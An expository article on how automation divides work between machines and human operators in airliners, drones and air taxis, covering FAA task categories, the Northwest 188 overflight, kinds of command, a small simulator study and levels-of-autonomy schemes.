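# Human attention and responsibility in highly automated aircraft

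## What a pilot does, and what automation takes over

In highly automated aircraft, machines do most of the flying while a person gives the orders and oversees the result. The person may sit in a cockpit, as airline pilots do, or at a desk on the ground, as the crews of large military drones do. Some newer designs are more automated than airliners, so the person states a destination or a whole task and software works out how to fly the aircraft.

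Automation is nearly as old as powered flight. *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (National Research Council, 2014) traces it to the Sperry autopilot of 1912, which could hold an aeroplane straight and level without anyone touching the stick. At a Paris show in 1914, an aeroplane with this device flew steadily past the crowd while both pilots stood on the wings. By 1947, a transport aircraft had crossed the Atlantic under autopilot, including take-off and landing. The Airbus A320 of 1987 was the first airliner with full digital fly-by-wire, in which computers turn the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces.

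"Pilot" suits someone in a cockpit. "Operator" better suits someone at a desk because it covers the person who commands or oversees the flight, whether aboard or on the ground. Aviation law also uses "operator" for the airline or other organisation that runs the flights, so calling that organisation the "operating company" avoids confusion.

### The tasks of a flight

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, divides pilots' work into tasks to decide how many pilots a large aeroplane needs. In Appendix D to its design rules for transport aeroplanes, the FAA (2011) lists six "basic workload functions": flight path control, collision avoidance, navigation, communications, operation and monitoring of engines and systems, and command decisions. The FAA adopted the list in 1965, and *Appendix D to Part 25* listed the same six functions in June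 2026.

Controlling the flight path means holding the right attitude and engine power, so that the aircraft goes where the pilot intends at a safe speed. Navigating means knowing where the aircraft is and where it should go next. A pilot must also keep clear of other aircraft, the ground and dangerous weather. Pilots communicate mostly with air traffic controllers, who clear aircraft to climb, turn or descend and pass them from one radio frequency to another as they cross the country. Managing systems covers the engines, fuel, hydraulics, electrics, cabin pressure and de-icing. Command decisions include whether to carry on, turn back, divert to another airport or abandon a landing.

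It makes sense to consider automation task by task. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) argues that designers automate specific tasks, not the aircraft as a whole, and that a label like "autonomous aircraft" is too broad to set requirements by. Even "navigating" may need splitting into smaller tasks. The framework also distinguishes control automation, such as an autopilot, which changes what the aircraft does, from information automation, which calculates and displays things such as fuel needs or system health. A display can correctly show an engine fault, but it does not fix the fault.

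### Who does what in an ordinary airliner

Three devices do most of the automatic flying. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold or change heading and altitude. The autothrottle sets engine power to control speed. *Perspectives on Overseeing the Safety of the U.S. Air Transportation System*, by the US transport department's inspector general (Scovel, 2019), reports that modern autothrottles can do this from take-off to touchdown, though some small regional jets have no autothrottle. The flight management system is a computer that stores the route as a list of positions, called waypoints, and guides the autopilot from one to the next. Pilots once had to give the autopilot each command directly. Now they type in or upload the route, and the automation can control the aircraft from just after take-off until it lands.

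*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, describes four combinations in which crews use these devices. With all of them on, the aircraft follows the programmed route. In "tactical" use, the autopilot still flies, but pilots set a new heading, speed or altitude on a panel. In what the auditors call manual flight, used mainly for take-off, initial departure and landing, a pilot steers by hand, following markers on the display, while the autothrottle controls power. With all of the devices off, the pilot flies without their help, for example to avoid another aircraft or recover from a stall.

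The four are a handy description, but they are not quite a progression. *Flightpath Management* (2022), an FAA advisory document for airlines, points out that crews switch the features on and off independently, in combinations that do not fall into neat levels.

The table sets out the usual division of work. Details differ between aircraft types.

| Task | What automation commonly does | What the pilots still do |
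| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlling the flight path | Moves the control surfaces and sets engine power | Usually take off and land by hand; select the automatic modes and check their effect |
| Navigating | Follows the programmed route | Enter and check the route; change it when controllers or weather require |
| Avoiding traffic, terrain and weather | Warns of nearby aircraft and rising ground; displays storms | Look out, respond to warnings, choose a way round |
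| Communicating | Carries text messages to and from the ground | Talk to controllers, change frequencies, accept or question instructions |
| Managing engines and systems | Regulates the systems, isolates some faults, displays alerts | Monitor, diagnose, work through checklists |
| Deciding to divert, turn back or stop | Calculates fuel and performance | Decide |

Automation does the most in the top two rows and the least in the bottom one. An often-cited FAA estimate is that airliners use automation for 90 percent of flight time. Scovel attributed the number to senior FAA officials, but it is a rough guess, because the Office of Inspector General found that the agency had no method for determining how often pilots fly by hand. The estimate also measures time rather than tasks, and an autopilot can steer for 90 percent of a flight while the pilots handle all the communication and make all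 the decisions.

### Workload, attention, situation awareness and responsibility

People often describe automation as "reducing the pilot's role", which runs together four different things.

Workload is the mental and physical demand that tasks place on a person at a given time. When the FAA judges how many pilots an aircraft needs, it considers how easily they can reach the controls, how many procedures they must follow and how urgently, and how long they must concentrate, both in normal flight and while diagnosing a fault. Considering both matters because, as the FAA warns, automation can lower workload in normal operation and raise it in demanding situations, including failures. A pilot who has had almost nothing to do for an hour may suddenly have to work out what a complicated system is doing.

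Attention is what a person is looking at, listening to or thinking about, and it is limited. Low workload frees attention but doesn't determine where it goes. Ordinary duties can distract a pilot as easily as idle activities can. The FAA gives the example of an airline that required an announcement to passengers whenever the aircraft climbed or descended through 10,000 feet. The announcement diverted the attention of one of the two pilots at a height where new altitude instructions and frequency changes are likely. The airline dropped the rule.

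Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. It takes knowledge as well as attention, because a pilot may stare at a gauge without knowing that the reading is abnormal for that engine at that stage of flight. The FAA describes good monitoring as comparing the instruments with a mental model of what the aircraft should be doing, and acting on any difference. A pilot whose model is wrong or outdated can look straight at evidence of a problem and miss it.

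Responsibility means having to answer for the safety of the flight, and rules and job descriptions assign it regardless of what the person is doing or thinking. In a two-pilot crew, one pilot is always "the pilot flying", and the FAA considers that pilot to be flying even while the autopilot steers. The agency's guidance to airlines, which is not law, is that the pilots remain responsible for the flight path at all times. The manufacturer also has a duty to design systems that perform their intended function, and the operating company must support the pilot before and during the flight.

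On 21 October 2009, Northwest Airlines flight 188, an A320, was carrying 144 passengers from San Diego to Minneapolis. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, reconstructed the events in its *Aviation Investigation Final Report*. The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet along its programmed route when a controller told the crew to change radio frequency. The first officer read the new frequency back correctly and probably began to dial it in, but never completed the change. The captain was likely out of the cockpit at the time. After he returned, the two pilots began discussing a confusing new system for bidding on work schedules, and both opened laptops.

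Controllers called the aircraft and got no answer. Text messages from the airline and at least nine messages about the flight's position appeared silently on the cockpit displays. After the last waypoint, the automation held the aircraft's heading and flew it past Minneapolis, still at cruising altitude. The pilots noticed only when a flight attendant called to ask about their arrival. They had been out of radio contact for about 1 hour 17 minutes. They turned back and landed, and nobody was hurt.

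Nobody measured the pilots' workload, but it cannot have been high, because the aircraft was steering itself and the first officer had time to tutor the captain. Their attention was on the laptops. The NTSB found that they had lost situation awareness and lost track of time. It gave the probable cause as their failure to monitor the radio, the instruments and the progress of the flight.

The pilots were still fully responsible for the flight. Within a week the FAA revoked their licences, and in its letter it reminded them of "the people for whom you are responsible" (Star Tribune, *FAA revokes wayward Northwest pilots' licenses*, 2009). The letter put the silence at 91 minutes, longer than the NTSB's figure. In its order, the FAA accused them of breaking four regulations, including the one against careless or reckless operation (Los Angeles Times, 2009). The pilots later agreed not to fight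 the revocations in exchange for being allowed to apply for new licences the following August (MPR News, *FAA makes a deal with NWA Flight 188 pilots*, 2010).

These pilots were breaking the rules, since airline policy banned laptops in the cockpit and their job was to watch. A case is harder to judge when the operating company tells a person that they may look away.

### In the cockpit, on the ground, and over several aircraft

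An onboard pilot gets information that no designer had to provide. They can feel a vibration, smell smoke or look out at the cloud ahead. If the automation does something odd, they can usually disconnect it and take the controls.

A remote pilot works at a control station, which may be on the ground, on a ship or in another aircraft. A radio or satellite connection, called the command link, carries instructions to the aircraft and sends reports of its position and condition back to the station. The pilot's only information about the aircraft is what its sensors measure and the link delivers.

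The link also limits how the pilot can fly the aircraft. In the 1990s satellite communication let drone crews sit far from their aircraft, but the National Research Council notes that the signal delay ruled out hand-flying in real time. Designers therefore had the aircraft follow waypoints and take off and land automatically. The first ground station for the Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, appeared in 1998 with no stick or rudder pedals. The link can also fail completely, so the more advanced drones can continue automatically without it.

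Someone who supervises several aircraft is even further removed from flying them. The FAA uses the phrase "one pilot to many" for concepts in which a group of people manages a larger group of aircraft. One person responsible for six aircraft cannot follow all six closely, so the arrangement depends on most of them needing no attention most of the time. It also depends on automation taking over some tasks entirely. The FAA sees this as a difficulty because pilots have traditionally dealt with problems the designers did not foresee, which is hard or impossible once they can no longer perform the task.

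### A cargo flight with a falling oil pressure

For example, a single-engine cargo aircraft might be flying a 90-minute leg between two small airports with nobody aboard. An operator on the ground has approved the route and remains in charge of the flight, but also has other work, such as planning the next day's loads. Forty-five minutes after take-off, the engine's oil pressure begins to fall.

Oil lubricates and cools the moving parts of the engine. If the oil pressure really is falling, the engine may stop, either within a few minutes or much later. The aircraft has no second engine, so it would then have to glide to whatever landing place is within reach. But the fault may be in the sensor. In that case the engine is healthy, and a hurried landing in a field would cause needless damage.

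An attentive pilot in the cockpit might see the needle drifting before any warning came on. They would check the oil temperature, because a rise would suggest that the problem was real. They would probably turn towards the nearest usable runway while still thinking about the problem, check the route for high ground and other traffic, tell the controller, and choose where to land. They would have done all six tasks on the FAA's list in a couple of minutes.

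On the cargo aircraft, an ordinary autopilot and flight management system would keep following the route accurately for as long as the engine ran. These systems hold a course, as they did over Minneapolis, but do not respond to oil pressure. Detecting the fall in pressure, judging whether it is real, picking a runway and warning other traffic are separate tasks that must be done even if the operator is on the telephone or the command link is down. If the operator is not required to watch, someone or something else must catch the failure.

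## What the operator commands: controls, flight path, goal or mission

How much attention the operator of the cargo aircraft can give to other work depends partly on what commands they must give to keep it flying. Some systems need constant stick inputs, while others need a destination and a few limits before departure and perhaps nothing after that.

An aircraft stays on course by feedback. A pilot or a computer measures what the aircraft is doing, compares it with what it should be doing, corrects the difference and measures again. Engineers call this cycle a control loop, and flying takes several of them, one inside another. The innermost loop holds pitch and bank and needs corrections every second or faster. The next holds heading, altitude and speed, over several seconds. In the third, the pilot or computer compares the aircraft's position with the route. In the outermost, they compare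 the route with the purpose of the flight, which may need attention only every half hour. From Sperry's autopilot to the flight management system, automation has mostly taken over the inner loops first, leaving the person to handle the rest.

### Four kinds of command

Under direct control, the person moves the control surfaces and sets the engine power. The FAA-funded study *Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle* (Martos and Duerksen, 2026) describes military drones of the 1960s that worked this way, with the position of the stick on the ground setting the position of the surfaces in the air. The person closes every control loop, correcting almost continuously and deciding everything, down to how steeply to bank.

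Under flight-path control, the person steers the aircraft, and the system moves the control surfaces and sets the power. On a hobby drone, for example, pushing a joystick forward makes the drone climb, and letting go makes it hold its height. EZ-Fly, a scheme NASA developed in the 1980s for non-pilots, can work much like a car. Turning a steering wheel turns the aircraft, moving the wheel in or out makes it climb or descend, and a thumb wheel sets the speed, as cruise control does. The system closes the two inner loops. The person makes an input whenever the path should change, which may be every few seconds near a landing pad and every ten minutes in cruise. They still choose the route, height and speed, and when to begin each turn.

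Under goal-oriented control, the operator states a near-term result, such as "land at that pad", and the system works out the turns, descent and speeds and flies them. The system therefore closes the navigation loop too. One command may cover several minutes of flight. The operator decides which result to ask for next and when to change it.

Under mission-level control, the person states the whole task and its limits, for example to deliver a load to a given place by noon, keep away from a town, and land with 30 minutes of fuel left. The system puts the goals in order and replans when the weather or traffic changes. The person may enter these instructions once, before departure, and add nothing more unless conditions fall outside the limits. They decide the purpose of the flight, its limits, and anything they have reserved for their own approval.

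Some systems combine these types of control or fall between them. The F-35B, a fighter that can land vertically, always has a computer between the stick and the control surfaces. In fast flight, moving the stick sideways sets how quickly the aircraft rolls, so the pilot still manages the bank angle, which is close to direct control. In a hover, the same movement sets sideways speed over the ground, which is flight-path control. An airliner's flight management system lies between flight-path and goal-oriented control, because the crew specifies the path point by point and the system follows it without choosing it.

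The kind of command doesn't determine whether the operator has to monitor the aircraft, which the FAA considers separately for each automated task. For example, an operator may enter "land at that pad" and still have to monitor the whole descent.

### Other meanings of "goal" and "mission"

Neither "goal-oriented control" nor "mission-level control" has a standard definition. Slides on unmanned aircraft hosted by the Federation of American Scientists list kinds of control close to the four above: a mission program loaded before launch, high-level commands such as "land" or "return to base", autopilot commands for heading, speed and altitude, and control by stick and throttle. However, the slides group the high-level commands and the autopilot commands together as "directed flight", although "return to base" leaves far more for the system to determine than a heading does.

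Several schemes use the words "goal" and "mission" in other senses. *Automation in the Cockpit* (1984) divides goals into mission, functional and task goals, so a mission is one kind of goal. The pilot, the computer or both may pursue a goal. *Advanced Algorithms of Collision Free Navigation and Flocking for Autonomous UAVs* (2021) reproduces four operating modes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A "fully autonomous" drone carries out a delegated mission and adapts to changes, much as under mission-level control. In the "teleoperated" mode, an "intermediate goal" is only a place to move to, and the operator must make sure that nothing is in the way because the drone cannot avoid obstacles. In the patent *Expert vehicle control system*, goals are targets that one layer of software sets for the layer below, and no person enters them.

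An operator can also use all of these in one flight. *Bridging the mission-control gap*, a paper on drone control, notes that operators may switch between manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes during a single mission, and says that how best to combine them is an open question.

### Ten minutes of the cargo flight

Suppose a storm builds across the route in the ten minutes before the cargo aircraft's oil pressure begins to fall. The aircraft must pass north of the storm, and a controller also asks for a 1,000-foot climb. The counts below are illustrative.

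| Kind of command | What the operator enters | What the operator decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct control | Several hundred small movements of the stick and rudder, with throttle changes for the climb | Everything, including how steeply to bank |
| Flight-path control | About six inputs: the new altitude, a climbing speed, a turn north, two turns round the storm and one back onto the route | How far from the storm to pass and when to turn |
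| Goal-oriented control | Two inputs: reach a point north of the storm at the new altitude, then rejoin the route | Which side to pass and where to rejoin |
| Mission-level control | Nothing, if the system can take the controller's instruction itself; otherwise one input, the new altitude | Nothing new; the operator set the distance to keep from storms before departure |

The first row is hypothetical if the command link runs through a satellite, because the delay rules out hand-flying. In the third row, the operator had to notice the storm, judge its movement and choose which side to pass it on, even though making two inputs in ten minutes can look like being nearly idle. Goal-oriented control removes most of the steering but still requires much of the attention. Only in the last row could the operator have spent the ten minutes planning tomorrow's loads, and then only if the system can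 detect storms reliably.

When the oil pressure falls, an operator using flight-path control has to choose an airfield and steer to it. With goal-oriented control, the operator still has to start the diversion, but can do so with one entry. A mission-level system could divert by itself, provided someone has specified that low oil pressure is a reason to abandon the delivery and listed the airfields it may use.

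### From handling errors to wrong instructions

A person who steers by hand can stall the aircraft, bank too steeply or land too hard. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simplified Vehicle Operations* attributes 47 percent of accidents in general aviation (roughly, civil flying other than scheduled airlines) to loss of control. A system that closes the inner control loops can block a command that would stall the aircraft, a function called envelope protection.

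There is some evidence that this works for beginners. Martos and Duerksen report that in NASA's simulator studies of EZ-Fly, people with no flight experience or training flew an instrument approach to the standard required of airline pilots. Flight tests in the 1990s gave the same result.

Most of the remaining errors are in the operator's instructions. The operator may pick the wrong one of two airfields with similar names, ask for delivery by noon but forget to say how strong a crosswind is acceptable, or tell the aircraft to return to base when there is a storm over it. Limits such as not circling over a school with a failing engine are easy to leave out because a human pilot would not need to be told.

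Wrong instructions are also harder to spot. A pilot who banks too far sees the horizon tilt within a second or two, but if an operator enters the wrong airfield, the aircraft flies there smoothly and accurately, and every indication of how well it is flying looks normal. The Northwest airliner that overflew Minneapolis, for example, was fully under control throughout.

Software can catch some of these mistakes. In the more automated of the two designs that Martos and Duerksen studied, the aircraft will not take off without a flight plan that ends in a landing with enough energy in reserve, and it rejects any later change that would break this condition. This check stops an operator from sending the aircraft somewhere it cannot reach, but not from choosing the wrong airfield within reach. The simulation described below did not measure how many handling errors an operating company would avoid,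 or how many wrong instructions it would get instead, because the researchers supplied the flight plans.

### Simplified vehicle operations

Manufacturers call the attempt to reduce the training needed to fly "simplified vehicle operations". The General Aviation Manufacturers Association, a trade body, defines this as the use of automation, combined with good human-factors practice, to reduce the skill and knowledge a pilot must acquire to fly at the required level of safety (quoted in Head, 2020, *Stick and rudder not required*). The association divides a pilot's abilities into 13 categories, from handling the aircraft to making decisions. Today a pilot in command must be proficient in all of them. Under the new approach, automation would take over some of them and would have to perform those more reliably than a human pilot does.

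Companies planning air taxis have a commercial reason to want this. Robin Riedel, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, said in 2020 that a commercial pilot's course probably takes two years and costs $80,000 to $150,000.

Making the aircraft easier to handle is not enough to shorten the course. Martos and Duerksen give the example of an instrument approach, in which the aircraft descends towards a runway by reference to instruments. An ordinary autopilot adds to the training, because the pilot must learn to operate it and recognise its failures, and must still learn to fly the approach by hand in case it fails. There is no point in teaching the pilot to fly the approach by hand, however, if the aircraft already depends on computers to move its control surfaces and the designer connects an equally reliable navigation system directly to those computers. If that combination fails, the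 aircraft is lost whatever the pilot has learned.

The U.S. Department of Transportation uses the term "fail-functional" for automation that keeps working after a fault and so needs no trained human backup. Its example is the digital engine controller found on many modern aircraft. The controller sets the mixture of fuel and air at all times, and pilots have no lever for it and don't need to practise setting it by hand.

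Automation of this sort is expensive. Carl Dietrich, who chaired the association's subcommittee on the subject, explained to Head's readers why manufacturers have usually avoided it. Because a qualified pilot is aboard anyway, he said, it is cheaper to build a system that detects a problem, switches itself off and hands over control. Justin Paines, then chief test pilot at the air-taxi company Joby, concluded that designers should avoid partial automation. That is good advice if full automation works, but Dietrich expects some faulty designs to get through certification in the early years.

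Martos and Duerksen estimate that even the less automated of their two designs would cut flight training in the most time-consuming subjects from 80 hours to 54.5, with hovering falling from 6.5 hours to 1.5. These are informed guesses based on their experience as instructors and on experiments with similar controls.

### Simplified flight controls in US law

Part of this idea is now law for small aircraft. The FAA published its Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) rule on 24 July 2025. Its provisions for certifying light-sport aircraft, which are small and relatively simple, took effect a year later, according to Gleim Aviation's *The FAA MOSAIC Final Rule Is Fully in Effect* (2026).

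Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special requirements for light-sport category aircraft with simplified flight controls*, a manufacturer may give an aircraft that designation if it meets three conditions:

- Automation handles the flight path and the available power, and the pilot can only intervene, without primary flight controls.
- The design inherently prevents loss of control under likely circumstances, whatever the pilot does.
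- The pilot has a way to stop or alter the flight quickly and safely, with protection against doing so by accident.

The second condition covers only "likely" circumstances. The first is hard to interpret, and The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reported that the rule's wording had caused confusion in the industry. The outlet describes simplified flight controls as a system in which the pilot commands the aircraft to climb, descend, speed up or slow down, which is flight-path control. But someone who steers the whole way with a wheel, as EZ-Fly allows, does more than intervene. Read literally, the first condition fits goal-oriented or mission-level control better.

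The pilot in command of an aircraft with the designation still needs the appropriate rating or privilege, plus training and an instructor's endorsement for that particular model, according to the FAA's *MOSAIC Fact Sheet*. For the first time, the rule also allows holders of the sport pilot certificate, which takes less training than a private licence, to fly helicopters. The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)* explains that they may fly only light-sport helicopters with simplified flight controls.

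### Three pilots and three beginners in a simulator

In a January 2026 study, Martos and Duerksen reported that people who had never flown "flew safer and more precisely" than licensed pilots. They were testing two packages of automation that they had proposed in earlier work for NASA. Their simulator represented a remotely piloted, battery-powered aircraft about as heavy as a Bell 206 helicopter. The aircraft had four rotors for vertical flight, and a wing and a pusher propeller for cruise.

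Three licensed pilots used the lower level of automation. They had controls modelled on the F-35B's, a conventional digital display and an autopilot that could follow a route, but they landed by hand and dealt with failures themselves. They had roughly 315, 4,000 and 7,600 hours of flight time, and none had experience with helicopters or other vertical take-off aircraft.

The other three people had never operated the controls of an aircraft, a drone or a flight simulator. They used EZ-Fly with automatic landing and failure handling. Their aircraft normally followed a flight plan, and they used the steering wheel when a controller wanted them to deviate from it. Everyone had some ground instruction and practised until they felt comfortable.

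The first task was a weight and balance check. Before take-off, someone must check that an aircraft is not too heavy and that its centre of gravity is within limits, because a badly placed load can make it unsafe to fly. Without warning, the researchers gave the three pilots a pencil, paper and a four-function calculator, and all three failed to find the centre of gravity. They had learned the method for their licences but had since relied on apps. The three beginners were shown the calculated results on a screen, and all of them corrected the loading by saying what to move.

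The two groups did different tasks. The pilots' control station included a weight-and-balance calculator, but they could use it only to check an answer they had worked out by hand. Martos and Duerksen acknowledge that they set up the test this way to argue that aircraft need a certified calculator. The comparison does show that pilots can lose a skill required for their licence once they stop using it, but it gives no reason to think that a beginner would load an aircraft more safely than a pilot with the same screen.

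Automation then flew an instrument approach for both groups as far as the missed approach point, where a crew that cannot continue to land must break off. From there, the pilots disconnected the autopilot and flew by hand to a hover 10 feet above the runway number, while the EZ-Fly aircraft flew itself there. The EZ-Fly aircraft kept closer to the planned track, and all three arrived at exactly 10 feet. Only one pilot did so, but this comparison is between software and manual flying. All six participants had to turn the hovering aircraft onto the runway heading by hand and hold it there, and all stayed within the 10 degrees that the FAA allows in its test for commercial helicopter pilots. None met the same test's requirement to stay within two feet of a chosen point, and the researchers attributed this largely to their own failure to mark the point clearly. The simulation had no wind.

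The researchers also put a fighter jet on the runway to see who would notice. All three beginners did. One broke off the approach before the staff could remove the jet, so the researchers used that person's practice run for the measurements. Two of the three pilots saw the jet in good time, and the third noticed it only while passing over it, on a downward-facing camera. The groups were so small that this difference amounts to one person, but both groups had to look for obstacles themselves, and the beginners managed it. Martos and Duerksen recommend that a person view every landing site live and approve the landing at about 50 feet, because databases and sensors can miss things.

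The largest difference came when the battery cooling failed. The battery would last four to five minutes if the aircraft kept flying on its wing, but only seconds if it switched to the rotors, which use much more power. The pilots needed to turn back at once and land on the runway as an aeroplane would. All three saw an amber "Battery Temp" message, waited to see whether the temperature would settle, and turned back too late. At 70 degrees Celsius the system shut down the rotors to prevent a fire, which the pilots had not fully understood it would do.

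In the other group's aircraft, the automation detected the fault, loaded a new flight plan, locked the controls unless the person overrode it, and landed. All three beginners did almost nothing and got back safely.

The pilots' training helps explain their failure. Their briefing described an amber light as a moderate problem that needed "timely, though not necessarily immediate, attention". Two of the three also had long experience of airliners, where amber means much the same. In this scenario, amber meant that they had about half a minute to act. The display showed neither how fast the situation was worsening nor how long they had left, and by the time the warning turned red, a safe landing was no longer possible. Martos and Duerksen concede that the warning system may have contributed. If a pilot follows the briefing and still loses the aircraft, that is at least as much evidence of a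 problem with the briefing or the display as of a problem with pilots.

In the last test, a battery pack failed. The pilots got a red message, returned immediately and landed, as did the automation in the other group. The pilots may have reacted faster because they had just failed the cooling test. Still, three people who had been unable to save the aircraft after an amber message did save it after a red one.

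Three of the six participants failed the cooling test, and all three were pilots. If group made no difference, the chance that all three would be pilots is one in 20. That is suggestive, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the groups differed in experience, controls, displays, training and, most importantly, who had to deal with the failure. To separate these effects, the study would have needed pilots using EZ-Fly and beginners using the F-35B controls, and it had neither. Even a few such sessions would have made my guess about the cause unnecessary.

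The three successes with EZ-Fly also reflect the software more than the people, because the same software ran the same emergency procedure each time, after the researchers had tested it to make sure that it worked. A system that failed one time in three would still get through three flights about 30 percent of the time. The automation did not misjudge the fault or choose a bad landing site in any scenario, and a beginner could have done little if it had. The study supports a narrower conclusion than its headline, but a useful one: a person with very little training can oversee a simulated flight through two serious failures if the automation recognises both and responds correctly. The researchers also make proposals on the separate question of how reliable such automation must be.

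### A soldier, a tablet and a Black Hawk

A real helicopter has also flown under similar commands, according to its manufacturer. Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Soldier Becomes First To Plan And Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025) describes an August 2025 military exercise in Michigan with an optionally piloted Black Hawk, which can fly with or without a crew and was fitted with the company's MATRIX automation. A sergeant first class in the Army National Guard, who was not a trained aviator, learned to command the helicopter from a handheld tablet in less than an hour.

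A soldier on a Coast Guard boat on Lake Huron planned and commanded a helicopter supply flight from 70 nautical miles away. After the helicopter was unloaded, he directed it around an oval circuit while soldiers aboard made two parachute drops. In a second exercise, the helicopter hovered while soldiers attached a 2,900-pound water tank. In the third, it picked up rocket launch tubes six times in the same way, and a soldier on board commanded a simulated medical evacuation. The supply flight looks like mission-level control, though Lockheed Martin does not describe the limits the soldier entered or how much the system replanned. Directing the helicopter around a circuit is closer to goal-oriented control.

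People were therefore aboard for at least some of these flights, but Lockheed Martin does not say whether any of them were safety pilots, ready to take over, or who else was supervising. An earlier demonstration did have safety pilots in the cockpit. Lockheed Martin's *Command an Autonomous Black Hawk Helicopter from 300 Miles Away* (2024) describes how Stephanie Hill, a company president who is not a pilot, used a tablet in Washington to make a Black Hawk in Connecticut take off, hover, fly a circuit and land.

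The company was announcing a success and had a product to sell. It does not say how many attempts, mistaken entries or interventions there were, and it mentions no failures during the flights. Its account is good evidence that someone can learn to enter these commands within an hour, but learning what to do when the aircraft cannot carry them out may take much longer.

### Why "levels of autonomy" can mislead

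Numbering the four kinds of command as levels of autonomy, much as many published scales do, can obscure how designs differ. In 2022 an FAA advisory committee on drones proposed four levels, each combining how much the system does, how many aircraft one person oversees and whether that person can step in. A real design may have these in any combination. Martos and Duerksen tried to match the levels to their own designs. They put the EZ-Fly package at Level 3, where one person typically supervises many flights, although each person in their simulation had one aircraft. They put a more automated design at Level 4, where a human generally cannot intervene, although a human could change that aircraft's route by uploading a new plan.

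In *Coming to Terms*, Daniel Newman (2020) makes the more basic objection that autonomy has no levels because it is a yes-or-no matter for each task. A system works under supervision when a person is watching and is able and willing to intervene, and autonomously when the person could intervene but isn't watching. In his view, the developer therefore builds automation, and the user grants autonomy by trusting it. The same drone might make a simple trip autonomously in good weather and need supervision for a harder job on the same flight. Newman describes this so-called "partial autonomy" as a mixture of supervised and unsupervised tasks. He would keep the scales but rename them "levels of automation".

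One reply is to give each task its own level. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) describes an aviation scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (autonomous), with separate definitions for controlling the aircraft, navigating, communicating, managing systems and making command decisions. The cargo aircraft might score 4 for navigating and 1 for managing systems. Averaging the two would hide the low systems score, which is the one that matters when the oil pressure falls.

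This deals with the bundling but doesn't answer Newman's point about supervision, since a score describes the machine and he is describing what somebody does with it. He is probably right about the word. But a regulator has to approve an aircraft before any user has decided whether to trust it, and an operating company has to write job descriptions before the flight. Both need to know which tasks the system can perform with nobody watching, and under what conditions. They can learn this from a description such as "Follows its route unwatched in clear weather; needs the operator to judge engine faults", but not from "Level 3".

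## When a person must watch and when not

A command can be broad or narrow, and a person may or may not watch the system carry it out. Real systems include all four combinations. The operator of the cargo aircraft could send it off with a single mission command and still have to watch it for the whole flight. The computer that controls fuel to its engine makes constant small corrections, and nobody watches it.

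| | Someone must watch | Nobody has to watch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A narrow command, such as a heading or a power setting | An airliner's autopilot holding a heading | A digital engine controller setting the mixture of fuel and air |
| A result or a whole task | An airliner landing automatically | A "drone-in-a-box", which watches over a site from its own docking station |

In the left-hand column, a person must monitor the aircraft closely enough to notice a failure and correct it. The crew of an airliner that is landing itself do little by hand, but they must be ready to break off the landing. The Black Hawk that a company president commanded from a tablet in 2024 belongs in the same cell, because safety pilots sat in the cockpit. In the right-hand column, the designer must assume nobody will notice a failure unless the system reports it.

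### The FAA's four categories

In September 2025 the FAA proposed four categories of automation, separated by three yes-or-no tests.

| Category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot perform the task? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

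Assistive automation helps the pilot perform a task. For example, markers on an airliner's display guide a pilot who is steering by hand. Supervised automation, such as an airliner's autopilot, performs the task itself, but the pilot must watch it to recognise poor performance and correct it or take over. Alternative automation needs no watching while it operates, but it may work only in some conditions, and the pilot performs the task in the rest. With autonomous automation, the pilot has no way to perform the task, so the automation must respond properly in every possible condition.

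The FAA does not assign particular equipment to the categories, but the engine controller is autonomous under its tests because the pilot has no mixture lever. The most demanding category therefore already includes a component of many ordinary piloted aircraft.

The three yes-or-no tests could produce eight combinations, but the FAA leaves out one that matters for newer designs, in which a person must monitor automation that can do a task the person cannot. The FAA excludes this by requiring supervised automation to let the pilot perform the task. The soldier who commanded a Black Hawk from a tablet could watch the helicopter descend, but without pilot training he could hardly have taken over and flown it. By the FAA's tests, he could not have been supervising its flight path. Either somebody else was supervising it, or the automation had to be good enough to need no supervision.

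The FAA classifies tasks because it wants the categories to help determine how reliable the equipment must be and what the pilot must know. Both vary within a single aircraft. On the cargo aircraft, the engine controller would be autonomous and the route-following might be alternative, but the oil-pressure display is only assistive because someone still has to interpret the reading. A regulator who called the whole aircraft "autonomous" would have to either demand an automatic response to low oil pressure, which this aircraft lacks, or overlook its absence.

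The FAA acknowledges that when tasks are sorted one by one, their combined complexity can become a significant risk, because one person has to manage them all and predict what the systems will do early enough to intervene. An operator with a dozen tasks in three categories also has to remember which ones to watch. The FAA suggests that designers merge automated tasks into a few high-level ones, which would leave the operator fewer to remember.

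### Management by exception

Two years earlier, Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues (2023) had published a scale for drones in *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations*. JARUS, the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems, is a group of national drone regulators. The scale rates each function of a drone from 0 to 5. EU Drone Port's summary of the document, *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation*, uses control of airspeed to illustrate the levels.

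At Level 0 (manual operation) the pilot works the throttle without measuring airspeed. At Level 1 (assisted operation) the system displays the speed and its upper and lower limits. At Level 2 (task reduction) the pilot sets a speed and the machine adjusts the power to hold it. At Level 3 (supervised automation) the machine also chooses the speed, and the pilot supervises. At Level 4 (management by exception) the machine chooses the speed and alerts the pilot if the speed goes outside set limits. At Level 5 (full automation) nobody expects the pilot to monitor the speed or intervene at any stage of the flight.

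Going from Level 2 to Level 3 changes what the pilot commands. The machine chooses the speed at both Level 3 and Level 4, so those levels differ only in whether a person must watch continuously. At Level 3, the person monitors continuously and needs enough information to step in. At Level 4, management by exception, the system performs the task unwatched and alerts a person when there is an issue. That person must be available and able to intervene.

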